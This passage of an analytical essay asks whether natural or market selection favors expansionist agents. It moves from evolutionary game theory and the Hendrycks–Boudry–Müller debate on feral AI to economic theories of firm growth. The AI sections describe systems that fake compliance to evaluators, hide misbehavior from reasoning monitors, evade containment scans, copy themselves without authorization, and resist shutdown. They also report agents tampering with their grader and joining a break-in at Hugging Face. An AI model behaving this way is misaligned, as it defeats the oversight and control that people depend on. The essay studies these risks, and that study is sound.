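| First overvalues by 5 | 40.7 | 37.3 | 1,450 | 1,394 |
| Both overvalue by 5 | 40 | 40 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

If the rival kept producing 38, the biased agent's extra output would reduce its own fitness to about 1,438. But the rival sees that the biased agent is set on producing more, and cuts back to 37.3. That raises the biased agent's fitness to 1,450, so the bias spreads. Once both agents have it, each is worse off than when both were accurate, but neither agent gains by going back to being accurate, because an accurate agent facing a biased one gets only 1,394.

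Selection here produces agents that want to expand more than is good even for their own growth. It doesn't favor unlimited ambition, because against an accurate rival any bias above about 10 does worse than no bias. Undervaluing output also does worse than no bias. An agent that undervalues its output by 5 gets about 1,425, while its accurate rival produces more in response and gets about 1,495. The theorem shows that some departure from maximizing fitness survives, but in this market the departure is toward growth, so the theorem gives little reason to expect an agent with a bounded goal to survive.

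In other games, evolution favors altruism. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) surveys this research and describes a model by Helmut Bester and Güth in which agents may care about each other's results. If more effort by one agent makes effort more worthwhile for the other, altruism survives, because an altruist's effort encourages its partner to work harder too. When the size of this effect is one half, the stable agent puts a weight of 0.75 on its own payoff and 0.25 on its partner's. If the effect is equally strong but negative, the weights become 1.25 and −0.25, so the stable agent is spiteful and would give up some of its own payoff to make its rival worse off.

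Aggressive agents also benefit when others can recognize their goals. Suppose that in the hawk-dove game above some agents love fighting, while the rest care only about their own fitness and can recognize the fighters. The rest give way to a committed fighter, since 0 is better than −15. Among themselves, they each choose to fight 40 percent of the time and get 6 on average. Alger and Weibull describe populations in which the two types coexist. With a prize of 20 and an injury cost of 50, the two types do equally well when about 48 percent of the population are committed fighters. Both then average about 3, half as much as in the original mixture.

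### When rivals cannot see an agent's goals

A distorted goal helps an agent only if rivals notice the distortion. If a rival can't see that an agent overvalues its output, and such agents are rare, the rival keeps producing 38. The biased agent then gets 1,438 instead of 1,444, and selection removes it.

In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya analyzed games between two agents with a finite number of actions, both when the agents can see each other's goals and when those goals are hidden. According to Alger and Weibull's explanation of the result, when goals are hidden, the agents in any stable population must behave as fitness maximizers would. The result assumes a large population in which agents meet at random. If agents meet their own kind more often than that, perhaps because offspring stay near their parents, selection can favor agents that act partly as they would want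 everyone to act.

When goals are visible, Dekel and colleagues found that a population can be stable only if its behavior is efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give everyone a higher payoff if everyone adopted it. A prisoner's dilemma illustrates why. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In a population of fitness maximizers, everyone defects and gets 1. Newcomers who like cooperating with others who cooperate can recognize each other and get 2, while still defecting against everyone else. They do as well as the fitness maximizers when they meet one, and better when they meet each other, so they can take over.

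This seems to conflict with the market in which both agents end up overvaluing their output, since each gets 1,400 there but would get about 1,504 if both held back to about 31.7 units. The results differ because the example from Heifetz and colleagues lets only the size of the bias vary, while Dekel and colleagues allow any new goal to appear, including one that makes an agent hold back when it meets its own kind and compete as hard as the others when it doesn't. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* makes a similar point about newcomers that mimic an inefficient population, but adds that such conditional strategies take more effort to learn and carry out than simply pursuing a goal. If that extra effort outweighs the gain from cooperating, the wasteful expansion could last.

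Real agents probably have partial information about each other's goals. Heifetz and colleagues also study their market when each agent sees the other's bias with some random error. As long as the error has a maximum size, selection still doesn't remove the bias, and in a working paper they found that it settles at the same value as before. Their general theorem doesn't extend to this case, because most games with uncertain goals have many equilibria and the theory doesn't determine which one the agents would reach.

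The result for hidden goals restricts what agents do more than what they want. A type might want only to count sand, but grow exactly as a fitness maximizer would while it had rivals. The two types would then be equally fit, so selection would not favor either.

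## The argument that natural selection favors expansionist AI

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would probably make the most influential AI systems selfish, even if nobody designed them that way. The argument has three premises: AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, competition weakens people's control over which systems spread, and selection that people don't control tends to favor selfish behavior, such as seeking power and avoiding shutdown. If all three are true, expansionist systems could take over by spreading more than their rivals.

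### Hendrycks's premises

The conditions for natural selection come from the biologist Richard Lewontin. *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, lists three: the members of a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. AI systems seem to meet these conditions. They differ in their skills and in the tasks people give them, and people copy some far more than others. Developers often build new systems from old ones, and even when they start afresh, they reuse old designs and data. The systems don't have to reproduce as animals do, because the Price equation requires only some resemblance between successive generations. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, which companies improved by imitating each other's successes.

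This premise is easy to accept because it implies little. The conditions guarantee that some traits will spread, but they don't determine which ones. Web browsers also meet the conditions, and nobody expects selection to make them dangerous to their users.

The second premise is about control. Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has written successful advertisements for a year. The company stops checking each one, then lets the AI plan whole campaigns, and eventually gives it a bank account and the power to hire people. Competitors that keep checking everything are slower and lose business. Some companies also loosen the rules their AIs follow. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option open to an AI with the rule "don't break the law," and some others, so it will sometimes do better.

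In the third premise, a system is "selfish" if its behavior helps it spread at the expense of others, whatever its goals. Suppose two systems do the same work. Staff can switch off the first in a minute, but switching off the second would stop the payroll for a week. A manager looking for savings will probably delete the first. The second survives because it is inconvenient to remove, even if survival is not one of its goals. Seeking power can also help a system survive and spread. A system that obtains more computing power and wider permissions gets more done, so its owner keeps it and other companies copy it.

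Natural selection sometimes produces cooperation too, but Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people. Relatives help each other because they share genes, but people and AI systems share none. Partners trade favors while each has something to offer, and people may eventually have little that a very capable AI needs.

Hendrycks also expects AI systems that can edit their own values to end up valuing their own spread above everything else, because systems that value anything else would lose out. This goes further than the theory of hidden goals supports, since systems with other goals lose out only if those goals sometimes lead them to pass up growth.

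### Wolves and dogs

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they don't think this reveals much about what future systems will be like. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree, with clear cases and marginal ones.

| Feature | Clear case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random errors and the mixing of parents' genes | Perhaps mostly deliberate changes by engineers |
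| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| Size of steps | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| What decides which variants spread | Survival, with nobody choosing | People with purposes of their own |

Inheritance from many sources weakens selection among lineages, because rivals can soon copy whatever gave one lineage its advantage. But it may not stop bad traits from spreading. If a habit of grabbing processors made one company's system more profitable, other companies could copy the habit within months, without waiting for that system's descendants to take over.

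Boudry and Friederich emphasize the last row most. Biologists usually count a population as domesticated when people control its reproduction. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a definition of natural selection that covers both wolves and dogs, but draws a conclusion that is true only of wolves. They argue that AI systems have so far been like dogs, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

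This seems right about the first premise, but Hendrycks has a second premise, that competition will take the choice away from people. If it does, his conclusion no longer depends on the definition. The dispute is therefore mostly about control, which can be effective without being complete. In the earlier example, a company could cancel a large fitness advantage by correcting one in six of the expansionists' copies.

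Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich would call these systems domesticated because people would decide which ones to copy.

### Markets that reward obedience

Even if people choose every system, competition might push them into choosing dangerous ones. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some risky technologies safer. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much less dangerous, partly because passengers want safe flights. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would lower safety standards. Regulation helped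 in both cases. If customers and regulators want obedient AI, fierce competition may select for obedience.

Boudry and Friederich consider two ways in which AI is different. It has so many uses that regulators can't list everything that might go wrong, and engineers don't fully understand how the systems work. They answer that AI with many uses will also be tested in many ways, and that breeders succeeded for centuries without understanding inheritance. Either difference could make AI more dangerous, but neither is a particular reason to expect it to be selfish.

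The airline comparison works because passengers share the risk of a crash, which gives them a reason to choose safe airlines. But a company that uses a ruthless trading program may make money while other people bear the losses, so companies would tend to choose ruthless programs unless regulators stopped them.

Obedience also doesn't rule out expansion, because an obedient program will try to dominate a market if its owner wants it to. If buyers select for obedience, AI systems will pursue their owners' ambitions, and how much they expand will depend on which owners prosper.

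Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They call this "going feral," like a domesticated animal that escapes and breeds freely. They illustrate the danger with a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight inside a walled park for control of a factory that builds copies of the winners.

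They add that even feral systems might escape blind selection, because intelligent ones could plan their own evolution. But a system that designs its own successors controls how its lineage varies, not whether the lineage survives competition with others. Similarly, many companies that plan their products carefully still go bankrupt.

### The exchange over breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish two ways AI might evolve. In breeder scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and people lose control. Ecosystem scenarios have reliably produced cheating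 and parasitism even among very simple programs, such as those in the simulation Tierra.

The distinction resembles the one between domesticated and feral systems, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI is getting closer to the second, feral scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry replied with a letter to PNAS and a longer essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that people choose the programming problems used in the tests, so the machine is still a breeder's tool.

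The two sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but disagree about how close it is. That disagreement rests on three narrower disputes: whether many breeders amount to an ecosystem, whether selecting for intelligence weakens control, and whether trying to contain systems breeds ones that evade containment.

### Many breeders

Anyone can download some AI models, modify them and pass them on. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that when thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors do this, the process is more like ecology than breeding. A company may select for obedience, while the platforms that use its model select for the ability to hold users' attention and criminals select for skill at attack.

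Boudry answers that domestication has nearly always worked this way. Countless farmers produced medieval crop varieties with no central plan. Because breeders want different things, AIs should also be less likely to all turn out the same, just as dogs have become many breeds. Criminals who breed an AI for attack may do great harm, but the harm comes from what the criminals want.

Part of the disagreement arises because the definitions combine two things that can come apart: who sets the criteria and who controls copying.

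| Case | Who sets the criteria | Who controls copying |
|---|---|---|
| One company tests variants of its own model | The company | The company |
| Digital organisms compete inside a sealed computer | Nobody | Researchers, who can end the experiment |
| Thousands of people modify and share a model | Each user | Nobody overall |
| Programs copy themselves across the internet | Nobody | Nobody |

The first case is a breeder scenario and the last is an ecosystem scenario. Shared models fall between them. Every selector of shared models has a purpose, as Boudry argues, but nobody can stop the process, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue.

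Purposeful breeders can also produce a result that none of them chose. Suppose ten breeders each run the same number of AI systems. Nine keep the number constant, while the tenth breeds systems that earn enough to pay for 5 percent more copies each period. After about 45 periods, half of all the systems belong to the tenth breeder. The other nine didn't want this, and the tenth may have wanted only a return on an investment. Variety among breeders slows convergence on one type of AI only while no breeder's systems are much better than the others at funding their own growth.

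### Selecting for intelligence

Animal breeders have mostly selected traits that don't make animals harder to control, such as fur color or the taste of their milk. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the PNAS paper from Szathmáry's institute, contrasts this with AI, where developers select for cognitive ability. Cognitive ability is the advantage that lets people control other species, so selecting for it would make AI systems more likely to deceive people and escape.

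Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for greater ability for decades, and they now far outplay every human, but they are no harder to control than before. Boudry thinks an intelligent system won't desire to dominate unless someone programs that desire into it or blind selection produces it over thousands of generations.

To escape, an AI needs both the ability and a reason to try. Selection for intelligence directly increases only the ability. Chess programs are a poor test of that effect because their skill applies only to chess. An agent that repairs software has to navigate unfamiliar computers and work around obstacles, and those skills would also help it escape a restricted system.

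An AI can also try to break out just to get a better test score, without a desire for survival or power and without generations of competition in the wild. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI involving roughly 1,200 AI agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This counts against Boudry's reassurance but doesn't support a Darwinian explanation, since it looks more like goal-driven behavior than the product of selection for escape.

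Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even when people control it completely. As systems become more complex, evaluators can judge them only by behavior, and behavioral tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs by looks and behavior long before anyone knew about genes.

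That makes the problem familiar, but it can still cause harm. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures. If customers then use it for a billion tasks, they should expect about 10,000 catastrophic failures. A fault in an AI system is also present in every copy, whereas a dog that turns vicious after passing its breeder's inspection can harm only the people near it.

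### Containment and evasion

Antibiotics kill the bacteria that can't resist them and leave the ones that can. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect imperfect control of AI to select in the same way for traits that let a system evade it. Boudry agrees that this would happen with feral systems.

Suppose 10,000 unauthorized programs are running, and ten of them can hide from the software that searches for them. No program copies itself between scans. A strict scan deletes 99 percent of the visible programs, and a weak one deletes half.

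| | Programs left, strict scan | Share that can hide | Programs left, weak scan | Share that can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| After one scan | 110 | 9% | 5,005 | 0.2% |
| After two scans | 11 | 91% | 2,508 | 0.4% |

The strict scan selects much more strongly for hiding, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry claim, but it leaves 11 programs instead of 2,508. If the survivors doubled every day, they would exceed 10,000 again in ten days, and 91 percent of them could hide. So the strict scan is a good idea if someone can find a way to detect the remaining programs within those ten days. It also works completely if none of the original programs can hide, because selection can't favor a trait that no program has.

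People who control the copying of AI systems can copy the ones that comply, so a system can survive by behaving well, which a bacterium exposed to an antibiotic can't do. Lo and Zhao model this with four inherited types of system. Self-directed systems put all their resources into copying themselves, while compliant systems spend some on helping people. Display systems only appear to help, and escape systems copy themselves where nobody can penalize them.

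In their example, compliance reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, display by 15 percent and escape by 20 percent. Evaluators misjudge 10 percent of self-directed systems and 10 percent of compliant ones, and any system they judge to be self-directed loses a share of its offspring. If that share is 30 percent, a compliant system's growth is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.873 of what it would be if neither compliance nor the penalty reduced it.

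| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Type that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. A weaker penalty isn't worth avoiding, and a stronger one hurts compliant systems so much when evaluators penalize them by mistake that faking compliance works better. With half the error rate, even the harshest penalty would favor compliance. But if faking compliance were less of a burden than complying, no penalty would make compliance win. Containment thus selects for evasion when evaluators make many mistakes or when evasion is little burden, and it selects for compliance under other conditions.

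Boudry and Friederich reply that an appeal to deception assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, because an AI would have to be selfish already to fake docility. But in the model, selection needs only one variant that happens to pass the evaluation while serving itself. That variant doesn't have to understand the evaluation or intend to deceive anyone.

Something similar can happen in training. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment that penalized AI models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehavior instead of stopping.

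### When helping people pays

Selection can favor helpful AI even without penalties. In the main part of Lo and Zhao's model, copies of the same AI system share software and equipment, so one fault can stop them all. People then help restore them, and may prefer to restore systems that have been useful.

Suppose a self-directed lineage grows by 20 percent in a normal year and a helpful one by 10 percent. Every tenth year a fault stops every copy, and people restore 80 percent of the helpful copies but only 10 percent of the self-directed ones. Over ten years, the self-directed lineage shrinks to about half its original size and the helpful one grows by nearly 90 percent, even if neither intends anything.

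The helpful lineage's advantage depends on AIs needing people to restore their copies. If the self-directed lineage could restore half its copies on its own, it would grow to about 2.6 times its original size over the ten years and overtake the helpful one. The advantage also depends on people being able to tell the two lineages apart and continuing to check. Checking takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits of having helpful AI, each person does better by leaving the checking to others. Lo and Zhao find that selection among humans can then eliminate the people who check.

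Training AI systems to be helpful before people lose control would not be a lasting solution if helpfulness no longer gave them an advantage afterward. In the model, the less helpful types then gradually take over. Escaped domesticated species are a partial parallel. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on these species, notes that domestication is not always a one-way process, although it can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild.

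Boudry doubts that feral AI would be catastrophic. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and neither computer viruses nor antivirus software has gained a lasting advantage in decades. But a parasite needs its host, and an AI system might not need people. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems that can't recover without people can't drive the human population to zero, while those that can recover alone sometimes do. According to the HUN-REN account, self-copying systems would also compete with people for resources. Boudry concedes that humans drove several large mammals to extinction through such competition, but expects feral AI to face opposition from obedient AI as well as from people.

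### What to measure

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want centralized and complete human control over AI reproduction. They admit that nobody agrees on how great the danger is, but argue that governments should prepare for the worst when the possibilities include the collapse of society. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm, citing opponents who blocked vitamin-enriched rice that could have prevented blindness. He still supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents. Some current AI systems have copied themselves without authorization. Müller and colleagues don't attribute this to evolution, but think it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

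Regulators would need a way to recognize that scenario. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose assessing whether a system can create copies or new instances on its own, whether changes to it persist, what produces those changes, what pressures favor some versions over others, and what the system can reach in the outside world. Under their proposal, developers would keep records of each system's ancestry, and rules would forbid actions such as obtaining cloud computing without permission.

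These conditions are mostly yes-or-no, but the danger might be measured by the average number of unsupervised copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. If 100 copies leave an average of 0.9 successors each, about 12 remain after 20 generations, compared with about 670 if the average is 1.1. Containment could therefore succeed without being perfect, as long as it kept the average below one and evasive variants didn't push it back up.

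### Spreading and wanting to spread

Several writers object that AI systems have no drive to spread, however many copies people make. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that organisms have such drives because they must maintain themselves or die. Evolution gave animals internal substitutes for natural selection, such as the dislike of bitterness that makes an animal spit out a berry that might have killed it. Language models, by contrast, produce things for people and take their goals from users' requests. If people keep the models that serve them best, selection favors usefulness, which doesn't seem to require an urge to survive.

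*Instrumental succession*, another 2026 paper, similarly warns against assuming that engineered systems will behave like evolved organisms. Boudry goes further and says that a language model's ability to deceive people has no effect on its future spread. That seems too strong. If flattery keeps customers paying, the company has a reason to run more copies of a flattering model and to build its successors the same way. Hendrycks also predicted this kind of selection for seeming useful.

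Agents that get their goals from users sometimes go beyond what the users asked for. The agent ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency during its training, though it had no instructions to do so. Users can also ask for expansion directly. An agent told to grow a business will pursue growth for as long as the instruction lasts, even if it has no drive of its own to expand.

Heylighen's argument is about the goals of AI systems, while most of Hendrycks's is about which systems spread. A translation program might run on a billion phones and do nothing to prevent its deletion. Another program might have a strong drive to copy itself but never leave the laboratory because its developers notice and delete it. The number of copies is therefore weak evidence of a system's goals. Observing what the system does when people stop copying it and it has a chance to copy itself would provide better evidence.

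The difference affects how people could stop the expansion. If customers and companies do all the copying, they can end the expansion by stopping, though each may hesitate to stop first. A system whose goal is to spread might resist being stopped. Selection could also spread agents with bounded goals. If a million people each launched a sand counter that stopped after finishing its beach, sand counters as a type would have expanded enormously, even though each one's goal was limited to a single beach.

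## Whether markets select for firms that grow

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether firms grow because the people running them want growth or because markets eliminate firms that don't grow. Economists can test these explanations more directly than AI researchers can, because they can ask founders about their goals and then track the firms for years.

Many models of market selection are about profit rather than growth. A firm that maximizes profit expands only while expansion is profitable, and it may pay its profits to its owners instead of reinvesting them. It therefore may stay smaller than a firm that maximizes growth, which will accept lower profits to become larger.

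### Managers who want growth

William Baumol proposed in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959) that managers of large companies try to maximize sales. He assumed that managers make the decisions, that their pay and standing depend more on sales than on profit, and that shareholders leave them alone as long as profit stays above some minimum.

Suppose a company makes q units at a cost of 20 each and has to charge a price of 100 − q to sell them all.

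| What the managers maximize | Output | Sales revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 40 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Sales, if shareholders insist on a profit of 1,575 | 45 | 2,475 | 1,575 |
| Sales, if shareholders accept any profit | 50 | 2,500 | 1,500 |

Even unrestrained managers stop at 50 units, because selling more would require a price so low that revenue would fall. The model explains why a company might become larger than its owners want, but not why it would keep growing. Baumol later suggested that managers maximize the growth rate of sales instead.

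Robin Marris also made growth the goal in *The Economic Theory of "Managerial" Capitalism* (1964). His managers want their company to grow quickly, but they also want to keep their jobs. Faster growth means launching more new products, and beyond some point additional products earn less. It also uses profits that could have gone to shareholders. If the share price falls far enough, an outsider can buy the company cheaply and replace the managers.

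In a simple version, a company has assets of 100 and funds growth from its own profits, and investors require a return of 10 percent. The company is then worth its dividend divided by the gap between 10 percent and its growth rate.

| Growth per year | Profit | Dividend | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.0 | 16.0 | 160 |
| 2% | 15.6 | 13.6 | 170 |
| 4% | 14.4 | 10.4 | 173 |
| 6% | 12.4 | 6.4 | 160 |
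| 8% | 9.6 | 1.6 | 80 |

Shareholders do best when the company grows at a little under 4 percent. If a takeover would cost an outsider 15 in fees and disruption, the managers can safely grow the company at 6 percent, since the outsider would gain less than 15 by slowing it down. If a takeover would cost 100, they can grow it at 8 percent.

The threat of a takeover also applies to managers who don't want to grow at all. The company is worth 160 at zero growth too, so if a takeover cost only 10, a buyer could profit by removing either a manager who refused to grow or one who grew at 6 percent. A company with outside shareholders may therefore be unable to stay small when growth would pay.

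In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), Edith Penrose looked for causes of growth inside the firm. She argued that firms nearly always have resources they are not fully using, partly because resources come in whole units. If a filling machine handles 300 bottles a day and a labelling machine handles 500, a firm must produce 1,500 bottles a day to use every machine fully. Managers also get faster at familiar work, which leaves them time to plan something new. Each expansion brings in more resources that don't quite match one another, so the incentive to grow keeps returning.

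Penrose thought management limits how fast a firm can grow, but not how large it can become. New managers need time working with the existing team before they are much use. If each manager can train one newcomer in four years, the team can at best double in that time, however much money the firm has. A company run by AI agents might avoid much of this limit, because it could copy an agent that already knew the business.

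In these models, growth comes from the managers' goals, because the managers would keep pursuing size, or finding uses for idle machines, even if every competing seller disappeared. The only rivals essential to any of the models are Marris's takeover bidders, and they often limit growth.

### The argument from survival

Other economists tried to explain firms' behavior without relying on managers' motives. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) traces this approach to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman. Alchian argued in 1950 that firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intend. Friedman added in 1953 that a firm will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand if its behavior happens to match what a profit maximizer would do, and will otherwise tend to lose resources. Economists could therefore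 treat firms as if they maximized profit, even if managers followed habit or guesswork.

Alchian was more cautious, because a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. If every bakery in town is badly run, the least bad one can survive for decades.

Friedman's argument also assumes that profitable firms use their profits to expand, an assumption Sidney Winter challenged in the 1960s. Suppose one firm earns 20 percent a year on its assets and reinvests a tenth of that, while another earns 8 percent and reinvests nine tenths. The first grows by 2 percent a year and the second by 7.2 percent. After 20 years the first is about one and a half times its original size and the second is four times its original size, although the first was always much more profitable. This kind of selection favors firms that combine profit with a willingness to reinvest, and a firm that reinvests little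 puts little pressure on its rivals.

Winter and Richard Nelson later raised another difficulty, which Blume and Easley (2002) quote in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*. The most profitable way of running a firm may change with market conditions. Buying grain early might be the best policy while few millers do it and the worst once they all do. Selection would then keep favoring different policies.

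Firms can also survive by hurting their competitors. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that when firms are large enough to affect the market, a firm that gives up some profit may outlast profit maximizers if it harms them more than itself. Suppose two firms each make 30 units at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Each earns 900. If one raises its output to 36 and the other doesn't respond, the first earns 864 and the second 720. If the less profitable firm is more likely to close, the first has improved its chances of survival by giving up profit. Selection then favors a firm that produces more than would maximize its profit. Unlike the earlier example of producers who overvalue their output, this one doesn't depend on the rival noticing the firm's aims and backing down.

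### Patience and accurate beliefs

Blume and Easley built a full model of Friedman's argument. Each capitalist owns one firm and can't borrow or invest in other firms. Production takes one period, and doubling a firm's inputs doubles its output. Everyone correctly foresees prices. Each capitalist decides how much of the firm's revenue to consume and how much to reinvest.

In this model, survival depends on the return on investment combined with patience. Suppose one capitalist earns 8 percent and values next year's consumption at 95 percent of this year's, while another earns 12 percent but values next year's at only 90 percent. Multiplying gives 0.95 × 1.08 = 1.026 for the first and 0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008 for the second. If these figures persist, the first capitalist eventually drives out the second, despite earning a lower return. The second isn't making a mistake, since consuming early and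 ending up with almost nothing is the best plan for an owner that impatient.

When capitalists are equally patient, those who maximize profit drive out those who consistently earn less. But Blume and Easley find that the market may never settle down, because as some firms grow, prices change, and so does the ranking of firms by profit. In some of their examples, the economy cycles endlessly, and resources are repeatedly in the wrong firms.

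Adding investors makes selection less reliable. If all investors correctly predict which firms will do well, they never fund the others, so selection has no firms to remove. If investors disagree, some may fund badly run firms. Those investors' wealth can still grow, which lets them keep the firms alive indefinitely.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, study selection among traders. In an economy with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event, only patience and beliefs determine who survives. Suppose two people bet on a fair coin and divide their wealth between the outcomes according to their beliefs. One thinks the probability of heads is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 0.6. The second person's wealth, relative to the first's, rises by 20 percent after each head and falls by 20 percent after each tail, so it is down 4 percent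 after one of each. But enough patience can make up for the error. If the mistaken person has a discount factor of 0.98 and the accurate one has 0.95, the mistaken person gains on average. With incomplete markets, other preferences can also affect who survives, and people with inaccurate beliefs may last.

The 2002 model assumes that every capitalist always wants to consume more, so it doesn't include any with a bounded goal. The fate of such a capitalist seems to depend on what it does with its surplus. A sand counter that needed a little money each year and reinvested the rest would behave like a very patient investor and might end up owning a great deal, but its share of the economy would shrink if it gave the rest away.

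### Why profit maximizers can fail

Dutta and Radner reach almost the opposite of Friedman's conclusion by adding luck. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly, and it fails if its capital runs out. The owner decides how much risk to take and how much money to withdraw. Each addition to capital brings in less than the one before, so beyond a certain level an extra dollar is worth more to investors as a dividend than inside the firm. A firm that maximizes profit, meaning the expected value of its dividends with later ones discounted, pays out everything above that level. Because its capital never exceeds that level, a run of losses eventually makes the firm fail.

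Suppose a firm gains 1 with probability 0.6 each year and otherwise loses 1, and its profit-maximizing ceiling is 5. If it starts at 5, five bad years in a row will make it fail, and the probability of that is about 1 percent. It is certain to fail eventually, after 74 years on average. A firm that started at 5 and kept everything it earned would have an 87 percent chance of surviving forever. Dutta and Radner show that a firm can also have a chance of lasting forever if it pays out a steady amount that is less than its average earnings.

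A cautious firm still has to attract investors. If its business could return 15 percent and investors can get only 10 percent elsewhere, it can promise them 10 and keep the difference as a reserve. Selection works as Friedman supposed only if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Competition for funds would then leave firms no surplus to keep, and only profit maximizers would find investors. Copying software comes closer to this than copying a factory, but an AI company can keep its best programs secret and still needs processors to run them.

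As new firms keep entering, the survivors accumulate and profit maximizers become a negligible fraction of the total, but this can take a very long time. If ten firms like the one above start every year, their number levels off at about 740. If one firm that will never fail also starts every year, the firms that never fail take about 740 years to match that number. A higher ceiling slows the process further, since a ceiling of 10 would raise the average life of a profit maximizer to about 800 years.

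In this model, selection favors firms that accumulate more than profit requires, even if no competitor attacks them, because firms with larger reserves are more likely to survive bad luck. This resembles the case of the agent that buys more and more cameras to be sure its car is red, except that the firms need not want certainty. Dutta and Radner acknowledge that takeovers might change the result, because a company with a large pile of cash is an attractive target.

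### What real firms do

Most founders in the United States don't plan to build a large company. *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) uses a survey that screened 31,845 people in 2005 and identified 1,214 who were starting a business. Only 24 percent of these founders said they wanted the business to be as large as possible, rather than a size they could manage themselves or with a few key employees. The median founder expected to have four employees after five years.

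About half of the founders gave a reason for starting a business that wasn't mainly about money, such as being their own boss or setting their own hours. Only 34 percent mentioned income, and 41 percent had a business idea or wanted to create a new product. Those who started for reasons other than a new idea were less likely to want growth or to achieve it.

Their modest expectations were mostly right. Hurst and Pugsley also examine 2,617 firms that started in 2004 and were still operating in 2008. Over that time 42 percent added employees, but only 11 percent added more than five and fewer than 4 percent added more than ten. Among American firms between 10 and 25 years old in 2005, 86 percent had fewer than 20 employees.

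The survey of founders also allows a rough test of whether markets remove those who don't want to grow. Four years after the first interview, 162 of the businesses had revenue. Among their founders, 28 percent had originally said they wanted the business to be as large as possible, compared with 24 percent of the whole sample. With so few businesses, that difference could easily be chance. Either way, nearly three quarters of these businesses belonged to founders who had wanted to stay small. The market had clearly not removed founders with modest ambitions after four years, though that is a short time.

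Large firms nevertheless account for most of the economy. In 2007, firms with fewer than 20 employees made up about 90 percent of American firms with paid staff but only about 20 percent of employment. Firms that don't expand therefore remain common, but their share of the economy is small. The economist John Haltiwanger, who commented on the paper, stressed that even industries full of small businesses contain some very large firms. In retail, a few of these produced almost all the unusually high job creation between 2003 and 2005.

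If Friedman's mechanism were strong, profitable firms should grow faster. Alex Coad tested this in *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"*, which follows 9,721 French manufacturing firms from 1996 to 2002. Higher profits led to somewhat faster growth in employment and sales but slower growth in value added, which is the value of a firm's output minus the cost of the materials and services it bought. In *Exploring the processes of firm growth* (2010), Coad found that firms first hired more people, then their sales grew, and then their profits did, which looks more like the reverse of Friedman's sequence. Growth in profits was not followed by much growth in employment or sales.

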